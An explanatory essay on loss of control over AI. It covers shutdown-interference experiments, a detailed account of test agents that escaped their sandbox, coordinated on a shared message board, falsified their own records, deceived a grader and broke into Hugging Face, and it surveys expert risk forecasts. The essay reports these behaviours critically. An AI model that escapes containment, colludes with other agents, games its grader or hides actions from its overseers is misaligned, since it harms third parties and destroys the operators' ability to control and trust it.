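*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments at two Californian universities in which Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't. The lead researcher said the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of finishing the task, so the confusion that Google DeepMind found may not explain this result. But the scenarios were artificial, and the researchers don't know why the models behaved this way.

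Small failure rates also add up. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of ignoring a stop order. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agents are copies of one model, they may instead fail together, for example because they all misread the same wording. The company can't learn whether failures will be independent by testing a single agent.

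The biggest gap in shutdown tests, as evidence about control over outcomes, is that the researchers give the stop order themselves. In real use, someone must first detect a problem, understand it and decide to intervene. The tests also end before anyone has to manage without the system. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that ignores genuine stop orders is a problem whatever else is true, while consistent obedience is only one of several things people need to keep control.

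Testing the others requires experiments on people and organisations as well as models. The coin-toss trial, for example, measured what the analysts decided. An agent like the one in that trial could pass every shutdown test, and its users would still see no reason to stop it.

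## A real case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were supposed to be taking a security test, each on its own virtual computer, with no access to the internet or to one another. Nobody at OpenAI ordered a stop for eight days, because nobody there knew what the agents were doing.

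### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much its models could do without them. It had also unintentionally given many agents tasks that probably have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

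Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and many more soon joined in. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and it worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test used the main message board. By the end of 13 July these agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

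The agents reached the internet through previously unknown security flaws, and some learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. On 10 July one agent found exposed login details online that worked for Hugging Face accounts, and shared them on the board. The next morning, agents obtained secret data from the company's servers. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They copied four private collections of source code and a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

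Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last of their roughly 17,600 actions at 14:14 that day. The agents then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### How long people took to respond

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own report. METR did not investigate how OpenAI handled the incident, so no outsider has checked this part in the same detail.

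| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 0 |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices this and the message board | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store | 53 |
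| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI has rebuilt the store | 57 |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | 60–61 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 70 |

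The agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July and took their first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July (all times UTC). Under the timing condition for human control, OpenAI therefore had about 77 hours to prevent the break-in, but its alert came after 276 hours. Staff then needed only about five and a half hours to start shutting the test down. At that speed, they could have prevented the break-in if they had begun by 11 p.m. on 10 July.

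Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI did not notice that anything was wrong. The company already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. Before 8 July, however, people had noticed something wrong three times.

In late May an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages, but they let the test continue. After the crash on 4 July, the security team opened an incident the next evening, took the store offline and had a new one running about five and a half hours later. But it treated the problem as a software flaw. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it almost six weeks earlier. Testing resumed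 on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

The response therefore failed mainly at understanding. Staff had most of the relevant facts by the end of June, but different people held them, and nobody combined them to conclude that the agents were cooperating to get out. Staff did best at acting, though on 5 July they acted on the wrong diagnosis. Rebuilding the store erased the messages but left intact what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the first message board existed, and the model's agents soon made a new board by a different method.

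Even the final discovery, that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in, was partly accidental. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

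Hugging Face did better. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the agents' last action, and the company used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. It may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. By the time Hugging Face locked the others out, the attack had already lost much of its force.

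OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to prevent it, but so was the alert of 27 June. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore help more than the monitoring does. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to understand a problem before they stop it.

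### What the agents wanted

METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were hoping to learn how their test's automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper about ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the grader would examine how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

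OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that doing all this did not improve their score.

METR used an AI model to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
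|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting login details or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these tags closely, and OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions. But in both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

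Warning the agents that only the intended method would count seems to have made matters worse, because they responded by trying to hide the method they had used. Soares and colleagues predicted this kind of result in arguing against penalising an agent for deception. An agent with an impossible task also had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

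Helping other agents, one of the motives in the table, made the larger projects possible. Some experiments on the grader required an agent to risk failing its own task, and agents volunteered for them or gave in to pressure. One agent with plenty of its computing budget left hesitated to end its run early for the others, but agreed after they urged it on, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." A single agent sent around a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR saw hardly any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

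OpenAI traces some of this to training. It teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and they seem to have carried the habit over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Training had also directly rewarded some reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Such probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more frequent over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model.

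Nobody chose the result. OpenAI wanted to measure a model's abilities, and the agent that started the main message board was looking for help with a task it couldn't do. None of the motives in the table is a wish to rule anyone, but two-thirds of the agents sampled showed a general interest in login details and infrastructure, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. The break-in also fits a possibility Bales mentioned in passing, that many systems with modest goals could together do something none of them intended.

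### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

METR found no sign that the agents mistook the attack for part of the test. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did refuse. One looked at what was happening to Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an email account on a computer the agents had broken into. The agent that had found the Hugging Face login details vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

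Such scruples rarely made much difference. Of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The other agent had no right to give that order. Some models in the *ShutdownMod* experiments also obeyed fake orders, though those were orders to stop.

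The most worrying finding may be that the agents didn't alert people. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and some raised their concern on the message board instead. One hope for keeping powerful AI under control is that AI systems will watch each other. These agents did so closely for days, but the people responsible for them learned nothing from it.

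The incident isn't evidence that the agents would have resisted being switched off. OpenAI ended their runs from outside, without asking them to stop. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of the agents still running assumed a service had failed and decided to wait. The agents did violate other requirements of corrigibility by getting around restrictions they knew about and trying to deceive the system that graded them.

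### A near takeover or a badly guarded test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and agents whose runs were ending passed their work on to successors.

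Writing in late August, Cotra expects that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might come to control it, and governments that depended on its models would be at risk too. She notes that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and thinks they easily could have if people had been grading them.

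"More than halfway" depends on what one measures, and it isn't a probability. Cotra compares the agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness with those of earlier agents, and on these measures the change is startling. But the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken. The July agents never had to stay hidden from people who were looking for them, keep themselves running on computers nobody was paying for, or defeat anyone who could cut the power. They also put a great deal of effort into deception to get past a check that didn't exist. Her prediction about hidden operations is more useful than the fraction because it has a date and could be proved wrong.

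Others see mainly a failure of ordinary precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Much supports this view. Many of the agents shared one set of login details for the software store, and the store could reach the internet although the agents were not allowed to. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege would have ruled out both. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers use.

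A hundredfold is a big improvement, but applied crudely to the 1,200 agents on the message board, it would still leave 12, and the main board began with one. A dozen agents would have found it much harder to do what 700 did together, so the real benefit could be greater than these figures suggest. Even then, it wouldn't be sure to prevent the behaviour. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before using it, and the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

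The two readings can be combined. Weak safeguards explain why the break-in happened in July and why it lasted so long, but not why so many agents tried to get out or why they cooperated so readily once they had found each other. A company can fix safeguards within months, and OpenAI has already narrowed its agents' network access, locked away the research model and paused part of its training of new models, at considerable cost. It is less clear whether the company can change the agents' tendencies to escape and cooperate as quickly.

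OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It was a loss of control by the European Union's definition, because people couldn't reliably direct the agents, but not by the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because people regained control without too much damage or effort. It would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, because the published accounts don't suggest enough damage for a higher grade. People lost control over some AI systems but not over outcomes for society. Most users of either company would not have noticed the incident if the companies had not disclosed it.

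### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR praises its openness, but the investigation was narrow. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That left out the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigators spent six days at the company over three visits, up from the two days originally planned. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own staff.

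OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation requires letting outsiders run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. That could take weeks or months. Forlini also notes, as a smaller gap, that OpenAI's report doesn't include the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

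A more serious limit was that the transcripts were far too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), so METR handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing and received well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they also struggled to check. They caught the AI agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR concedes that it could not have ruled out deliberate deception by the AI agents it used.

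About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries. All those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. The main facts are probably reliable, because Hugging Face's own records support the account of the break-in, but conclusions about what the agents were thinking are less certain. OpenAI's response failed at the stage of understanding. If people already need AI to understand what AI did over five days, they are also becoming unable to manage that stage by themselves.

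### Similar incidents and the European response

OpenAI's report attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances. The exact circumstances may well be rare, but agents at other companies have also broken out of tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

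Two months before the break-in, METR had also published a report documenting 44 incidents at major AI companies. According to The Decoder's summary, the agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. The report makes it hard to treat the July break-in as an isolated event at one careless company, but it can't show how often agents behave this way, because nobody knows how many runs went normally or how many incidents the companies missed.

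The European Commission had the clearest powers of any regulator to respond, but only from 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside testing and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. The Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

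It is uncertain whether the law supports that in this case. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute it. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

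By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc reports that the investigations could open that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the replies.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises another difficulty, that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that apply only once a company offers a model to the public would have come too late in July, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing what they could do.

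## What experts judge likely, and why they disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio's panel published five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, lists three conditions that would all have to be met for loss of control. AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, they would need a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm. For example, an agent that can rent computers in the cloud has more opportunity to do harm than a customer service chatbot.

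When the panel wrote, models showed early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratories. Some had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks and could reliably finish only programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. They also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The panel concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, though the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

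The July incident made part of that judgement out of date. OpenAI's agents got past real security and kept a joint project going for days, though the incident didn't test whether they could survive without OpenAI's computers.

The panel gives no probability, so numerical estimates have to come from surveys and forecasts. It says that some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible because they think AI will never become capable enough or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The assessment's senior advisers held very different views themselves. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned of extinction, and Narayanan, who expects ordinary safeguards to be enough.

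### How wording changed the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results. AI Impacts asked many respondents to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving each of them one of three versions of the question.

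| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from an inability to control advanced AI is also extinction from AI advances, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large between the means would arise by luck less than once in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

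Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same effect elsewhere. For example, people may rate a deadly flood set off by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. But the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. The mean rose by only about a fifth.

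The survey therefore can't show how much of the danger researchers attribute to loss of control. "Inability to control" could also mean a rogue system to one respondent and a slow handover of decisions to another. And the question groups extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive in comfort.

Wording can matter far more than this. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to AI Impacts' framing for a different reason. It cites critics who think speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

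Researchers give a different picture when asked an open question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" In its own summary, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse, though they answered in summer 2024, before much of the recent progress.

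The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Newer panels

Two newer studies used questions about specific amounts of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts may revise their anonymous ratings after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were, the highest figure among the risks they judged most severe.

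A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The category covers AI that people misuse, AI that malfunctions, and AI that pursues its own aims, so 21.5% is not an estimate of lost control alone. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

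The other study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public for forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In a survey round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

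| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. LEAP's 1% by 2030 isn't directly comparable with the Delphi study's 21.5%, because LEAP's threshold for deaths is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times higher than the Delphi study's.

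LEAP's catastrophe question also counts only deaths, so a future in which AI systems made every important decision but nobody died would not qualify. Another LEAP question is more relevant to control. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. People would still run those countries, but most citizens would have lost much of their influence.

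Even a careful expert survey can be reported in a misleading way. LEAP, an expert panel, first reported a 23% probability that AI would match its rapid scenario by 2030. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. An expert certain that the scenario won't happen could still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute behind LEAP corrected its wording after critics, including titotal, pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

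### Powerful AI and lost control are separate forecasts

The most widely discussed forecasts of late 2026 concern how soon AI will outperform people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

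The forecast draws heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the figure were 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter, which would be much weaker evidence for 2027.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Neither thought the difference very important, because even a 20% chance would require a serious plan.

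These are forecasts of capability. For loss of control that requires such powerful AI,

P(loss of control) = P(AI becomes that powerful) × P(loss of control, if it does)

If Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought there was a 10% chance that people would lose control of such AI, they would put the total before 2029 at about 2% and 5%, respectively. Two other people who both gave 50% for the first factor, but 5% and 80% for the second, would get totals of 2.5% and 40%. Agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive can therefore leave most of the disagreement about control unresolved. The formula also leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people delegate to AI that is useful but far from superhuman.

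In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough within a year to overthrow the government. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate isn't limited to one year, so it doesn't conflict with the one-in-three estimate.

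Other researchers' estimates are hard to compare, and can't be meaningfully averaged, because they come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

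A worked example by the AI Futures Project puts the probability of irreversible loss of control at 75% if AI development goes ahead at full speed. This is one of the few published figures for loss of control itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it in a model that adds up the hazard month by month. If the total hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Halving the hazard lowers the probability to 50%, and halving it again lowers it to 29%. Reducing such a high estimate to a few per cent would therefore take very large safety improvements.

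### Where the disagreement comes from

Optimists and pessimists in LEAP disagree partly about how fast AI will progress, but they agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, which is again the timing condition for human control. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that its effects there look nothing like what Patel describes. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

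Other researchers dislike making predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. But the essay also says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. Their reluctance to speculate is therefore only weak evidence that they consider loss of control implausible.

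A second cause is disagreement about whether AI will have harmful aims of its own. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent thought only one, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people if the systems were far more numerous and capable, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice.

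The July agents' interest in login details should make sceptics somewhat less confident. Cotra says the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*). But sceptics can reply that better training could remove the habit. That reply will become much harder to defend if similar behaviour keeps returning in models trained to avoid it.

People also disagree about whether institutions will adapt in time. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others didn't. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI by 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have the ability. Governments would find it easier to supervise a few developers, but those developers would have more power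 to resist supervision.

Officials disagree about slowing AI development even when they take the danger seriously. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A US Treasury official rejected a pause in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The same article quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who considers a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". The Treasury official's objection is about what rivals would do, so it could be correct even if Burnham and Ball are right about the danger.

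Researchers may have become more willing to slow AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The size of the change is uncertain because the first question was about what would make researchers optimistic and the second was about what they favoured.

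Finally, experts disagree because they define loss of control differently, and some definitions leave out passive loss. An expert could reasonably tell LEAP that mass death is very unlikely and still expect people to lose most of their say over the economy. More evidence about AI won't resolve this difference in definitions. Surveys would need separate questions about the two outcomes, such as whether a national government will still be able to run its public services for a month without AI.

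### How much expert judgement can establish

The people who answer a survey may not be typical of those who received it. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. If such people were also more likely to reply, the results overstate the profession's concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this effect might be. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question, and their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The difference could also have arisen because the event took place more than two years later, or because its question specified that AI development would be "unimpeded".

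Financial interest is harder to adjust for because it can bias what experts say in either direction. Employees of AI companies know the most about unreleased systems but may also profit from them, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Warnings might also benefit a company, though, by making its product sound immensely powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports him saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their fears when they speak in public.

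In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow the whole industry down. Their warning seems more credible because a slowdown could reduce the value of the companies they work for, although a limit on everyone could also protect those companies from competitors.

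Nobody has a record of forecasting this kind of event, and forecasts of AI progress have been unstable. In the fourteen months before AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' average estimate of when AI would reach human level moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on how the question was worded. Averaging many rough guesses can still work well if people make different mistakes, but it helps less when they have read the same arguments and may be wrong for the same reason.

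Surveys show that concern about catastrophe isn't confined to a few campaigners, which is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but they can't establish whether the risk is 0.5%, 5% or 50%. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests tracking abilities and behaviour that would come before a loss of control, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to other machines or its resistance to being shut down, which researchers can observe now.

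By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether the AI Futures Project was right about superhuman AI researchers. A forecast that people will gradually hand over their influence to AI is much harder to check, because experts might still disagree about whether it has happened.
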